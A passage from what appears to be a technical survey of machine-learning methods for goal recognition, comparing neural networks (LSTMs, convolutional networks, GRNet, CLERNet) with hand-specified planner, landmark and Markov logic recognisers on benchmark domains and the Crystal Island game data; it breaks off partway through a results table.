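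The usual design predicts the goal from the hidden state after the last action. With attention, the network instead uses a weighted average of the hidden states after every action. It calculates a score for each state and converts the scores into weights with softmax. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 for the kettle, mug and grinder give weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. People can read these weights but can easily misinterpret them. The hidden state after the grinder also contains information about the kettle and the mug, so a high weight there doesn't prove that the grinder determined the prediction.

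### Maps and images

For navigation, Maynard and colleagues drew each trace on a map of 64 by 64 squares. Its four layers mark the starting position, the possible goals, the observed positions and the remaining walkable squares. A convolutional network slides small filters across the map. Each filter has a 3 by 3 grid of weights for each layer of its input and produces one number at each position. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a path bending around an obstacle does so in any part of the map. Later filters combine the results of earlier ones, and after the network's eight convolutional layers, each number depends on an area of 17 by 17 squares.

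In tests on single maps, this network was more accurate than two that received the agent's positions as coordinates. But the coordinate networks received at most ten positions and no information about obstacles, so the result doesn't show how much the convolution itself contributed.

Images of an environment contain far more numbers than a list of actions. In *Goal Recognition in Latent Space*, Amado, Pereira and colleagues compressed pictures of simple puzzles with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each picture was black and white and measured 42 by 42 pixels. The middle layer had 36 numbers, each pushed towards 0 or 1, which form the picture's latent code. To reproduce 1,764 pixels from these 36 bits, the network has to find regularities in the pictures, such as which tiles move together. Each puzzle needed its own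 autoencoder, trained on 20,000 pictures.

The researchers first used the codes to build a domain description automatically. A program compared the codes before and after each possible move. It recorded the bits that changed as an action's effects, and the bits that were always the same beforehand as its conditions. Standard planner-based and landmark-based recognisers could then use this description.

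In *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space*, Amado, Aires and colleagues (2018) replaced the description with an LSTM trained on between 224 and 2,520 traces per puzzle. The LSTM outputs a 36-bit code for the predicted goal, and the autoencoder turns that code back into a picture, so the network doesn't need a list of candidate goals. They tested it on three picture versions of a sliding-tile puzzle, two versions of a puzzle with lights, and the Tower of Hanoi, with six problems for each. With 30 percent of the states visible, the LSTM predicted the right goal in all but one problem. With 10 percent visible, it was right on between one and five of the six problems, depending on the puzzle.

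Ramírez and Geffner's earlier planner-based method seemed to do even better on some of these puzzles, but it returned long lists of goals. On the sliding-tile puzzle with handwritten digits, with 10 percent visible, it was always right because it always returned all six candidates. The long lists were largely due to the automatic domain description. With 30 percent visible, the method returned an average of 4.8 goals with that description and 1.3 with one written by hand, and the true goal was always among them. *LatRec+*, by the same group (Amado, Aires and colleagues), describes such long lists as a common problem for recognisers that use learned descriptions.

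The LSTM scored well only on goals that had appeared in its training data. On 150 problems with other goals, it never identified the right one. Its scores for how much of each goal it reconstructed ranged from 49 to 58 percent. If that measure counts matching bits, guessing would score about 50 percent. The encoding may be partly responsible. Before training, the researchers replaced the code of each observed state with a serial number, so two nearly identical pictures could receive unrelated numbers, and the LSTM had to learn any similarity between them.

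### The Crystal Island experiments

The Crystal Island studies are the longest series of comparisons between learned and hand-designed features. The original data came from 137 eighth-grade pupils at one school, who performed 77,182 actions and achieved 893 goals. These goals were of seven kinds, such as speaking with the camp nurse, testing contaminated food and submitting a diagnosis. After each action, a recogniser had to predict which goal the pupil would achieve next.

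Ha and colleagues used a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted logical formulas rather than a neural network. The model is only partly hand-specified, because people wrote its 13 formulas relating actions, places and goals, but a program learned the weight of each formula from the data. A goal that violates a formula becomes less probable but not impossible.

In 2014 Min and colleagues compared this Markov logic model with stacked denoising autoencoders. These networks begin training without goal labels. The program sets half of the inputs to zero, and the network learns to restore them from the rest, which it can do only by using correlations between inputs. For example, if players test food only in the laboratory, the network can infer a missing location from the type of action. The program trains each further layer in the same way on the output of the previous layer, then adjusts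 the whole network to predict the labelled goals. The best network predicted the correct goal for 62.3 percent of actions, compared with 48.4 percent for the Markov logic model.

Much of the network's advantage depended on how many actions it received. Averaged over the other settings, networks that received only the latest action scored 48.7 percent, about the same as the Markov logic model, and those that received five scored 60.4 percent. Adding a third hidden layer made no significant difference, and neither did including more detail about each action, such as which character the player spoke to.

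Min, Mott and colleagues next used LSTMs in *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Min, Baikadi and colleagues (2016) then compared all three methods in *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition*, using the original data and data from Uncharted Discovery, a related game for younger pupils. The second dataset covers 828 players and 12 goals. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

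| Data and year of the comparison | Always guessing the most common goal | Markov logic | Autoencoder-based network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island, 2014 | 26.6 | 48.4 | 62.3 | not tested |
| Crystal Island, 2016 | 26.6 | 55.2 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Uncharted Discovery, 2016 | 13.5 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 35.3 |

The Markov logic score rose between 2014 and 2016 because experts had written new formulas based on "discovery events", moments when the player learns something important to the story. This one feature removed about half of the network's lead. The networks still scored higher on both games, but the size of their advantage depends on how much work people put into the hand-specified model.

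The LSTM's lead over the older network is harder to interpret because the LSTM received the last ten actions and the older network received five. Even ten is a small part of the record, since players took an average of 86 actions to reach a goal. The LSTM had information about earlier actions only through the story milestones and the list of goals already achieved. A later version with two LSTM layers raised the score on the original data to 67.7 percent, and one with three layers scored 66.3 percent.

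A recogniser that adapts a game also has to find the goal early. Speed can be measured as the percentage of the actions leading to a goal that a model sees before it settles on the right one. On the original data, the LSTM averaged 53 percent and the Markov logic model 68 percent when Min and colleagues counted each sequence with a wrong last prediction as slightly more than 100 percent. Leaving out those sequences, which were 29 percent of the total for the LSTM and half for Markov logic, made Markov logic look the fastest, at 31 percent compared with 33 percent for the LSTM.

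Min, Mott and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, added data on where players were looking. They used a new version of Crystal Island with 12 goals, one of which covered off-task behaviour, and collected data from 140 pupils, 118 of whom had eye trackers. The game recorded a "look" action whenever a player's gaze rested on an object for more than 250 milliseconds. On 40 players held out for testing, an LSTM was right 39.7 percent of the time with gaze data and 37.2 percent without it. The most common goal accounted for 19.1 percent of the actions.

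The evidence that gaze helps is weak. While choosing settings for their models, the researchers compared LSTMs with and without gaze data in four configurations, and gaze data improved the score in only one. On the test players, a conditional random field, a non-neural statistical method for labelling sequences, did worse with gaze data (27.2 percent) than without it (33.7 percent).

In the same comparisons, one-hot vectors scored higher than learned embeddings in all four pairings, although the group's earlier work had found embeddings better. A designer therefore can't assume that learned embeddings will beat a simpler encoding.

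### The features that people still design

Min and colleagues listed "the elimination of labor-intensive feature engineering" among the advantages of their first LSTM. The LSTM did eliminate the need to write logical formulas relating a sequence of actions to a goal, because it learned these relations from the data.

However, people still chose what the networks combined. Maynard and colleagues objected in 2019 that the inputs to the Crystal Island networks were engineered rather than raw events such as mouse clicks and key presses. People had divided the camp into 39 places, sorted the players' behaviour into 19 types of action and picked four milestones in the story. Choosing the milestones requires knowledge of the plot, and Min and colleagues dropped them from the gaze study because they would have made the method harder to apply to other games. The gaze data also needed preparation.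 A program written for the study converted screen positions into object names, using a 250-millisecond threshold taken from research on reading.

The objection also applies to Maynard and colleagues' own networks. Their maps were already separated into starting position, goals, observations and walkable squares, and in their other tests the inputs were action names taken from hand-written domain descriptions. The puzzle pictures come closest to raw data, but the researchers still converted each one to black and white and trained a separate autoencoder for each puzzle. All these systems used learning much more to combine the inputs than to define them.

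People also decide what counts as a goal. In the original Crystal Island data, the researchers labelled every action with the next goal the player achieved. If a pupil wandered into the dining hall and happened to meet the cook, they labelled the actions leading up to the meeting with the goal of speaking with the cook. A network trained on such labels learns features that predict which goal a player will achieve next, and this may differ from the goal the player has in mind.

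In *Robust Player Plan Recognition in Digital Games with Multi-Task Multi-Label Learning*, Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues (2022) collected labels that were closer to players' intentions by having 144 pupils state their goals in a planning tool inside the game. These labels had a different fault, because pupils sometimes left completed plans in the tool. When the researchers automatically removed these plans, the average F1 score across five goal categories rose from 0.42 to 0.45. The inputs were again event types, event details and locations on the island, encoded as one-hot vectors.

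### What the learned features stand for

People can read and dispute a logical formula or a list of landmarks. The 20 numbers that represent an action in an embedding have no names, and a fact such as "has already tested the milk" may be spread over many memory cells that also serve other purposes. Maynard and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a meaningful explanation from a neural network remains difficult. This also makes errors harder to fix. Somebody can add a missing footpath to a planner's map, but a network that makes the same kind of mistake has no single weight to correct, so it is usually retrained on more examples.

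The puzzle codes are a partial exception, because the autoencoder can turn a predicted goal back into a picture for a person to check. The picture shows what the network predicted, but not why. Each of the 36 bits also need not correspond to something a person would recognise, such as the position of a particular tile.

When nobody can say what a feature stands for, it is hard to notice that the feature depends on a quirk of the data. Maynard and colleagues suspect that their networks relied on such a quirk in navigation tests. The program that generated the paths added some random detours, but it tended to choose the same route whenever several were equally short. The networks apparently learned these preferences, which helped them identify destinations early, while the shortest paths to several goals still coincided. The rival method compared only path lengths, so it could not use the preferences.

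The researchers consider this a strength, since people also tend to stick to familiar roads. That argument works if the training data reflects the habits of the people the system will observe. Here the data came from a path-finding program, and a network that has learned the program's habits may do badly with an agent that breaks ties differently.

The two-layer LSTM for Crystal Island may have learned a similar cue. Its accuracy rose during the first fifth of the way to a goal, fell until about two-fifths, and then rose again. Min and colleagues speculate that players often go on to a goal near the previous one, which makes the first few actions informative, and that crossing the large outdoor area then lowers the network's accuracy. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the network's early accuracy depends partly on the camp's layout, and moving the laboratory to another building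 would make those predictions worse even if the players' goals stayed the same.

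## Predicting the goal directly from the observed actions

The fully connected network in Maynard and colleagues' navigation tests is a simple direct classifier. It takes up to ten of the agent's positions as 20 coordinates, padded with zeros when the trace is shorter. Four layers of 200 units each process these coordinates, and a softmax layer gives a probability for each of the five destinations. The network has about 126,000 parameters, and the researchers trained it on 100 observed paths.

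### Cross-entropy and overconfidence

The training data pairs each trace with a single goal and contains no probabilities for the network to copy. The outputs can still become correct probabilities because of the way cross-entropy penalises mistakes. Suppose that among all agents that produce a certain trace, a share q(g) is pursuing goal g. These shares are the true posterior. If the network gives goal g the probability p(g), its expected cross-entropy on this trace is

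L(p) = −Σ q(g) ln p(g).

Reporting p instead of q changes the expected loss by

L(p) − L(q) = −Σ q(g) ln(p(g) / q(g)).

The natural logarithm of x is never greater than x − 1, so the sum of q(g) ln(p(g) / q(g)) is at most the sum of p(g) − q(g), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The change in loss therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only when p equals q for every goal.

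If 70 percent of people who reach for the kettle and then the mug want tea, a network that gives tea a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61. The expected loss rises to 0.76 at a probability of 0.9 and to 1.39 at 0.99. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) calls it a standard result that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that the loss rewards correct probabilities for each kind of input, not only on average over all inputs.

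The true posterior in this argument is the one for the population that supplied the traces, so if four out of five people in the training data want coffee, the network also learns a prior of 80% for coffee.

Training minimises the average loss on a limited set of examples, in which most long action traces occur only once. If the person in one of these traces wanted tea, the training loss is lowest when the network gives tea a probability of 1, even if the true posterior is 0.7. A network with enough weights to tell all its training traces apart can get close to that output. With two goals, if the correct goal's score is higher by d, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−d)). This is 0.127 when d is 2 and 0.007 when d is 5, and it keeps falling as d grows without ever reaching zero.

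*Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes how training keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the network classifies every training example correctly. According to *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), a network that has overfitted in this way tends to make confident mistakes on new data, so its cross-entropy on that data is high.

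Overfitting can explain the overconfident classifier in Anschel and Keren's tests on real traffic. Designers can reduce overfitting without replacing the loss function by collecting more traces, using a smaller network, or stopping training when the loss on held-out traces begins to rise. Maynard and colleagues used dropout, switching off 10 or 20 percent of the units at random during training so that the network couldn't rely on any particular one.

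### What each output stands for

In the network with five outputs, each output stands for one fixed destination on one map, so adding a sixth destination requires a new output and more training.

For their network that works on many maps, Maynard and colleagues replaced the five outputs with one for each square of the map. The network produces a probability distribution over all 4,096 squares, so a map can have any number of destinations, in any location.

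In planning problems, a goal is usually a set of facts that the agent wants to make true. Chiari and colleagues' experiments use 66 such facts for Zenotravel, a standard test domain about air travel. There are nearly 9 million ways to choose five of them. Many of these combinations are impossible, but a network with one output per goal would still be impractical. Their system, GRNet, therefore has one output per fact. An LSTM with attention takes the names of the observed actions as input, and a last layer gives each fact a number between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax outputs, these numbers need not add up to 1, because several facts can belong to the same goal. Training applies cross-entropy to each fact as a separate yes-or-no question, so the expected loss is lowest when each output is the probability that the agent's goal includes that fact.

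To choose among candidate goals, GRNet adds up the outputs for the facts in each one:

S(G) = Σ o(f), summed over the facts f in G.

Chiari and colleagues illustrate this with Blocksworld, in which an agent stacks blocks. With 22 blocks there are 506 possible facts: 462 of the form "X is on Y", 22 of the form "X is on the table" and 22 of the form "nothing is on X". The observer sees the agent pick up block C, stack it on B and pick up F. One candidate goal is to have F on C and C on B, and the other is to have G on H and H on F.

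| Candidate goal | Output for each fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F on C, C on B | 0.017 and 1.000 | 1.017 |
| G on H, H on F | 0.000 and 0.003 | 0.003 |

GRNet picks the goal with the score of 1.017. Nearly all of that score comes from C being on B, which the agent has already achieved. F being on C, which has not happened yet, adds almost nothing, even though the agent has just picked up F.

The score is useful for ranking goals, but it can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. Rescaling doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the method. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would give the first goal 0.997, while softmax, which Chiari and colleagues use to combine GRNet with a landmark-based recogniser, would give it 0.73.

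If GRNet's outputs are correct probabilities, their sum over a candidate goal's facts is the expected number of those facts that belong to the agent's real goal. Choosing the highest sum favours candidates with many facts. Suppose a trace leaves two possible goals that share no facts, one of 4 facts with a probability of 0.75 and one of 16 facts with a probability of 0.25. The small goal scores 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the large one 16 × 0.25 = 4, so GRNet would choose the less probable goal. The bias disappears when all candidates have the same number of facts.

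Olivato, Chiari and colleagues change the loss for a different reason in *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*. In Blocksworld, about 10 of the 506 facts are true for each example on average, and GRNet correctly predicts almost none of these true facts during its first 5 to 10 passes through the training data. The researchers divide each example's loss by its number of true facts so that examples with large goals no longer dominate early training.

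The division also corrects the bias towards large goals. In the example with goals of 4 and 16 facts, the new loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.92 for each fact of the small goal and 0.08 for each fact of the large one. The outputs then sum to 3.69 for the small goal and 1.23 for the large one, the same three-to-one ratio as the true probabilities. The sums always keep the ratio of the true probabilities when the goals share no facts, although the individual outputs are no longer the probabilities of the facts.

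In tests with half the actions visible and 70 percent of the usual training data, the new loss raised accuracy from 62 to 78 percent in Blocksworld and from 24 to 75 percent in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. With 90 percent of the data, it made almost no difference in Blocksworld and lowered accuracy in Logistics from 76 to 73 percent. In Blocksworld, the network trained with the new loss was also much less accurate with the larger training set (62 percent) than with the smaller one (78 percent), so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gains.

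### Networks against plan costs

Maynard and colleagues compared networks with cost-based recognition in five artificial domains. In navigation, an agent walks to one of five destinations on a map from the computer game StarCraft. In intrusion detection, a hacker pursues one of six goals on ten computers. In the kitchen domain, a cook prepares breakfast, lunch or dinner. The other two domains are Blocksworld, with eight lettered blocks and 21 words as possible goals, and Logistics, with six packages and ten possible goals.

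The baseline in navigation was the method that compares precomputed path costs. In the other domains, it was Ramírez and Geffner's formula with a planner that finds lowest-cost plans. Both baselines gave the goals equal prior probabilities, so fixing β at 1 did not affect which goal ranked first.

In navigation, both the convolutional network trained on a single map and the fully connected network were more accurate than the path-cost method. In the four other domains, a fully connected network trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples beat Ramírez and Geffner's method almost every time. The researchers had expected the cost-based methods to do better.

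Maynard and colleagues attribute the networks' lead in navigation to having learned which routes the path generator tends to produce, and suggest that the networks learned similar regularities in the plans of the other four domains. They didn't repeat the test with traces from another generator, so it isn't clear how much of the lead depends on these regularities.

At the start of a path, the network trained on many maps predicted the destination correctly about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five destinations. It could link a complete path to its destination, but a complete path is available only after the agent has arrived.

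The design of the network probably explains much of this failure. After nine layers of 3-by-3 filters, the score for a square depends only on squares up to nine steps away in each direction. While the agent is further than that from every destination, its path can't affect their scores. The single-map network avoids this limitation because its last layer combines information from the whole map. Maynard and colleagues suggest using networks with built-in planning steps instead.

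### GRNet against landmarks

Chiari and colleagues tested GRNet on six planning domains. For each domain, they used the planner LPG to solve randomly generated problems, then made 55,000 training traces by keeping between 30 and 70 percent of the actions in its plans. The test traces came from new problems and from another planner, LAMA. This partly answers the objection to the earlier comparison, because the network could not succeed merely by learning patterns specific to LPG's plans. The two planners may still produce plans with similar patterns, since both search for reasonably short plans.

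The table compares GRNet with a version of Pereira and colleagues' landmark method that gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. It shows the percentage of correct answers, with the landmark method first and GRNet second. When several goals tied for first place, a system received a fraction of a point.

| Domain | 10% of actions visible | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
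| Blocksworld | 20 / 23 | 39 / 52 | 53 / 71 | 72 / 85 | 89 / 92 |
| Depots | 25 / 33 | 48 / 60 | 66 / 75 | 79 / 85 | 93 / 92 |
| Driverlog | 25 / 40 | 41 / 65 | 59 / 78 | 76 / 86 | 90 / 91 |
| Logistics | 27 / 39 | 56 / 69 | 74 / 80 | 85 / 89 | 90 / 94 |
| Satellite | 41 / 46 | 74 / 75 | 84 / 88 | 92 / 96 | 96 / 99 |
| Zenotravel | 28 / 48 | 50 / 77 | 70 / 89 | 88 / 97 | 99 / 99 |

GRNet's average lead is 10 points when 10 percent of the actions are visible, 15 points when 30 percent are visible and less than 2 points with the complete plan. The lead is largest when the trace is informative but has many gaps. A landmark method gets little information from an action that isn't tied to a landmark, while the network can use any action that was more common with some goals than with others.

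In their 2022 preprint, Chiari and colleagues counted the landmark method as correct whenever the true goal was among those tied for first. Even so, GRNet was far ahead in Zenotravel with 30 percent of the actions visible, at 77.0 percent against 47.9. The rule for ties matters more when the whole plan is visible. In the later tests, counting such ties as correct puts the landmark method ahead in five of the six domains under that condition. In Blocksworld, for example, it scores 98.5 percent and GRNet 92.2.

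GRNet had more trouble with candidates that resembled each other. The landmark method scored 93.4 percent and GRNet 84.5 percent on Pereira and colleagues' original, smaller test set for Satellite, with 70 percent of the actions visible. Chiari and colleagues attribute most of GRNet's errors to very similar goals. When two candidates share all but one of their facts, the shared outputs add the same amount to both scores, so the choice depends on one output for each.

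The researchers sorted Zenotravel problems into nine classes by how many of the true goal's facts also appeared in other candidate goals. GRNet was less accurate when the true goal shared more facts, especially when only 30 percent of the actions were visible. The landmark method's accuracy varied less across the classes, but GRNet was more accurate in every class.

GRNet clearly outperformed one hand-specified method, but it might not beat the best one, since methods that calculate whole plans were more accurate than landmark counting in Wilken and colleagues' tests. GRNet also still depends on a written description of what actions do. It doesn't need the description to make a prediction, but LPG needed it to produce the training plans.

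### When learning from traces fails

In *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020) got much less favourable results for neural networks. They compared an LSTM with the landmark method and with XGBoost, a non-neural program that combines many small decision trees. They made the problems hard by choosing similar goals or random starting situations. In each setting with two goals, the same goal was the true one 80 percent of the time. The table gives accuracy after 70 percent of the actions, on 100 test traces per setting.

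| Setting | Landmarks | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block words, 2 goals | 86 | 96 | 79 |
| Block words, 5 goals | 64 | 64 | 78 |
| Logistics, 2 goals | 81 | 87 | 79 |
| Logistics, 10 goals | 69 | 47 | 49 |
| Grid, 2 goals | 1 | 96 | 98 |
| Grid, 10 goals | 0 | 59 | 21 |
| Bank customers, 2 goals | not applicable | 100 | 80 |
| Bank customers, 10 goals | not applicable | 74 | 9 |

The landmark method failed on the grid, which has no useful landmarks. It couldn't process the bank problems because they involve account balances, and the method doesn't handle numbers.

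In three of the four settings with two goals, the LSTM's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent no matter how much of the trace it received. It had apparently learned to predict the more common goal every time. This is consistent with the cross-entropy argument, because a network that finds no useful features minimizes its expected loss by assigning each goal a probability equal to its frequency.

The bank problems suggest that the LSTM was poorly trained. Borrajo and colleagues had added an irrelevant action, opening a savings account, at the start of every trace that led to buying a house. A planner would not connect this action with the goal, but a learned model can. XGBoost used it to reach 100 percent accuracy from the first tenth of the trace. The LSTM stayed at 80 percent, although this action alone was enough to identify the goal. The researchers had not tuned the LSTM's settings to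 the data, and they trained it for only ten passes through the training set.

Poor training is a less convincing explanation for Logistics with ten goals. The researchers tried 50 passes and a larger LSTM, but its accuracy didn't rise above about 50 percent. They attribute this to the many orders in which an agent can collect and deliver packages, which make regular sequences hard to find. However, XGBoost, which they say treats a trace as an unordered set of actions, did no better than the LSTM.

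Another possible cause is that the packages started in random places. The landmark method was given their locations, while the learners received only the names of the actions. GRNet also lacked the starting situation and did much better in Logistics. That doesn't rule this cause out, because GRNet had more than five times as many training traces, predicted facts instead of whole goals, and was tested on different problems.

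*Deep Learning approaches to Goal Recognition* (Serina, 2025) describes a network that does receive the starting situation. The network is a version of BERT, which was designed for text and processes a whole sequence at once. It first learns to fill in hidden actions in plans, then to score goal facts as GRNet does. It improved on the previous best results by an average of 8 percent in Depots, 9 percent in Driverlog and 4 percent in Zenotravel. The network's design and training also changed, so the gains can't be credited to the starting situation alone.

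### Labelling each action with the facts it serves

GRNet makes one prediction for a whole trace, but an observer who wants to help or stop an agent needs a new prediction after every action. *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) presents CLERNet, a system built for this purpose. Its LSTM scores every fact after each action, so each action in the training data needs its own label. The researchers report that labelling every action with the complete goal isn't effective. An action often contributes to only part of a goal, and the label would link it to the rest as well.

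Causal links identify the relevant part of a plan. Two actions have a causal link if the earlier one makes true a fact that the later one needs, and no action in between makes it false. A program works backwards from the end of the plan. If an action makes a goal fact true, the program labels the action with that fact. Otherwise, the program gives it the labels of the later actions that depend on it.

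Suppose block A is on C, and the agent wants B on A and D on C. It lifts A off C, puts A on the table, picks up B, stacks B on A, picks up D and stacks D on C. Putting A on the table and picking up B both get the label "B on A", because they prepare for stacking B on A. Lifting A off C serves both parts of the goal, since it lets the agent put A down and clears C for D. One version of CLERNet therefore gives the lift both labels, "B on A" and "D on C". The other uses only the nearest action that depends on the lift, which is putting A on the table, and labels the lift "B on A".

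With CLERNet, a program adds up the fact scores from all the steps so far and corrects the totals with written knowledge. It adds 0.1 to the totals of facts that were true at the start. If the network gives a fact a score above 0.4, the program resets the totals of any facts that can't be true at the same time as that one. For example, once the network predicts that B will be on A, the total for D being on A returns to zero. As in GRNet, each candidate goal's score is the sum of its facts' totals.

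Serina and colleagues used two measures. The first is the share of steps at which the top-ranked goal is correct. The second, convergence, is the share of steps at which it is correct and stays correct for the rest of the plan. If a plan has six actions and the top-ranked goal is correct after the first, wrong after the second and third, and correct from the fourth onwards, the first measure is 4/6 and convergence is 3/6. The table gives the results as percentages for GRNet, the CLERNet version with nearest-action labels, and a planner-based recogniser that also uses landmarks.

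| Domain | Correct steps: planner | GRNet | CLERNet | Convergence: planner | GRNet | CLERNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 38.9 | 41.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 44.2 |
| Depots | 46.6 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| Driverlog | 50.9 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 48.3 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Logistics | 49.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Satellite | 72.5 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
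| Zenotravel | 57.7 | 69.2 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 71.7 |

GRNet was correct at more steps than the planner-based recogniser in five domains, but its average convergence was no better. It often predicted the right goal and then switched to another. CLERNet converged better than GRNet in every domain except Logistics, where the two were equal. The planner-based recogniser still had slightly better convergence in Satellite, and it was the most accurate system in Satellite and Depots after the first tenth of the plan. Serina and colleagues think that landmarks in those two domains provide information that so few actions can't.

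The researchers ran CLERNet without the bonus for starting facts or the resetting of incompatible facts. Its convergence was still 44.5 percent in Blocksworld and 68.3 percent in Satellite, about the same as with them. The gains over GRNet in these two domains must come from the labels and the step-by-step predictions. The two hand-written components helped more in Depots, where they raised the share of correct steps from 45.8 to 50.6 percent, and in Zenotravel, where they raised it from 72.1 to 75.4 percent. Adding only the bonus for starting facts made almost no difference in Logistics. This is some evidence against the idea that learners do badly there because they don't know where the packages started, although a bonus of 0.1 is a crude way to use that information.

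CLERNet depends on written descriptions more than GRNet does. The program that labels the training data needs a description of what each action requires and changes, and the corrections need the starting situation and a list of incompatible facts. In return, one trained network can handle any problem in its domain whose actions and facts appeared in its training data.

Training for a single problem can give better results when the problem is small. Serina and colleagues compared CLERNet with a recogniser based on Q-learning on ten Blocksworld problems with five or six blocks and four candidate goals. The Q-learning recogniser was correct at 82.9 percent of steps and CLERNet at 48.8 percent. On ten problems with 8 to 11 blocks and 20 goals, CLERNet again scored 48.8 percent, while the Q-learning recogniser scored zero because it had not learned to reach the goals.

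## Learning how likely the behaviour is under each goal

A network can also learn only the likelihood, which the observer then combines with the prior using Bayes' rule. Suppose drivers take a certain road on 50 percent of their trips to A and 80 percent of their trips to B. If the two trips are equally common, a driver on that road is heading for A with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38. If trips to A then become nine times as common as trips to B, the observer keeps both likelihoods and changes only the priors. The probability of A rises to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.85.

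A direct classifier trained on equal numbers of trips to A and B will still give A a probability of 0.38, because its weights reflect the old prior. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives a correction that doesn't require retraining. It multiplies each output by the goal's new prior divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The multipliers here are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which turn 0.38 and 0.62 into 0.69 and 0.12. After rescaling, A again has a probability of 0.85.

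The correction assumes that only the priors have changed, which *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) calls label shift. If A became popular because the city widened the road to it, drivers heading for A probably use that road more often than before, so both designs need new data. The correction also needs accurate probabilities as input, and according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. If the classifier had given A a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.38, the corrected probability would have been 0.50.

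A separate prior is therefore more a convenience than a decisive advantage. The larger benefit comes from making the goal an input to the likelihood model, because a user can then ask about goals that were not on the original list. But the model has to predict the behaviour itself, including details that are the same for every goal, while a classifier can ignore details that don't help distinguish the goals.

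### Learning choices within a written plan library

*Using a Recursive Neural Network to Learn an Agent's Decision Model* (Bisson, Larochelle and Kabanza, 2015) keeps most of the hand-specified model. An expert writes a plan library, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones. A program then lists every hypothesis that fits the observed actions, where a hypothesis is a goal together with a partly completed plan. To rank the hypotheses, older recognisers require the probabilities that the agent will adopt each goal, use each method for a task, and take each action when several are possible. Experts can rarely supply these numbers, so Yappr, a recogniser from 2008, treats all options as equally probable by default.

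Bisson and colleagues' network learns to score whole hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a tree with a goal at the top and actions at the bottom. The network represents every action by 15 or 25 learned numbers, depending on the domain, and works upwards, calculating each task's numbers from those of its parts. It uses different weights for parts that the agent has completed, parts still to come, and rules about their order. The network then uses the numbers at the top of the tree to calculate a score between 0 and 1, and softmax converts the scores of all hypotheses into probabilities.

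The researchers tested the network on disaster management, the computer game StarCraft, and kitchen activities. It picked the wrong hypothesis in 10.1 percent of the disaster management test cases, 5.2 percent of the StarCraft cases, and 3.1 percent of the kitchen cases. On further scenarios, it ranked the true goal higher on average than Yappr did in all three domains. Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method did better at the start of the StarCraft scenarios. Each goal in these scenarios combined three tasks, and the plan-library methods could not consider the right combination until they had a hypothesis containing all three. The network overtook the cost-based method after about 40 percent of the actions.

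These results reveal little about whether the network can learn an agent's habits. In StarCraft and the kitchen, the researchers generated behaviour by choosing among the options with equal probability, which is what Yappr assumes. The network therefore had no habits to learn, and its lead must have some other cause.

The network also does not learn a true likelihood. Every hypothesis includes a goal, so the scores also depend on how common each goal was in training, and nobody can replace that prior separately. The probabilities are useful only for ranking hypotheses. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, softmax can never make one hypothesis more than e, or 2.72, times as probable as another. With ten hypotheses, the best one gets at most e / (e + 9), or 0.23, however strong the evidence.

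### Learning a policy for each goal by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings of the agent. A program acts in a simulator, receives rewards for reaching a goal, and gradually learns which actions lead there. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to build the Q-learning recogniser that Elhadad and colleagues later tested on agents with habits. The recogniser has a table for each goal, which lists a value for every action in every situation. The reward for reaching the goal is 100, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, so in a fully trained table the action that reaches the goal is worth 100, the one before it 90, and the one before that 81.

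To compare a table with a trace, the recogniser turns the table into a policy by dividing each action's value by the total for all actions available in that situation. On an open grid, a step away from the goal makes the journey two steps longer than a step towards it, so its value is 0.81 times as large. The policy therefore makes a step towards the goal only 1.23 times as probable as a step away. An agent following this policy would move very erratically, but the differences in probability can still be large enough to rank the goals.

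The recogniser then chooses the goal whose table is closest to the trace, without using a prior. One measure adds up the values of the observed actions. Another, based on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, adds up p × ln p, where p is the policy's probability for each observed action. The logarithm of the likelihood would instead be the sum of ln p. Since p × ln p is lowest at p = 0.37, an action that the policy takes 37 percent of the time counts as a closer match than one it always takes. This flaw does little harm while most probabilities stay below 0.37, as they tend to in such flat policies.

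The researchers compared this second measure with Ramírez and Geffner's method in three domains, with ten problems per domain and four deliberately similar goals per problem. The table gives F1 scores, with the learned tables first and the planner-based method second. The last column covers cases where the agent takes two wrong actions and then has to recover from them.

| Domain | 10% of steps visible | 50% | 100% | 50%, with wrong actions |
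|---|---|---|---|---|
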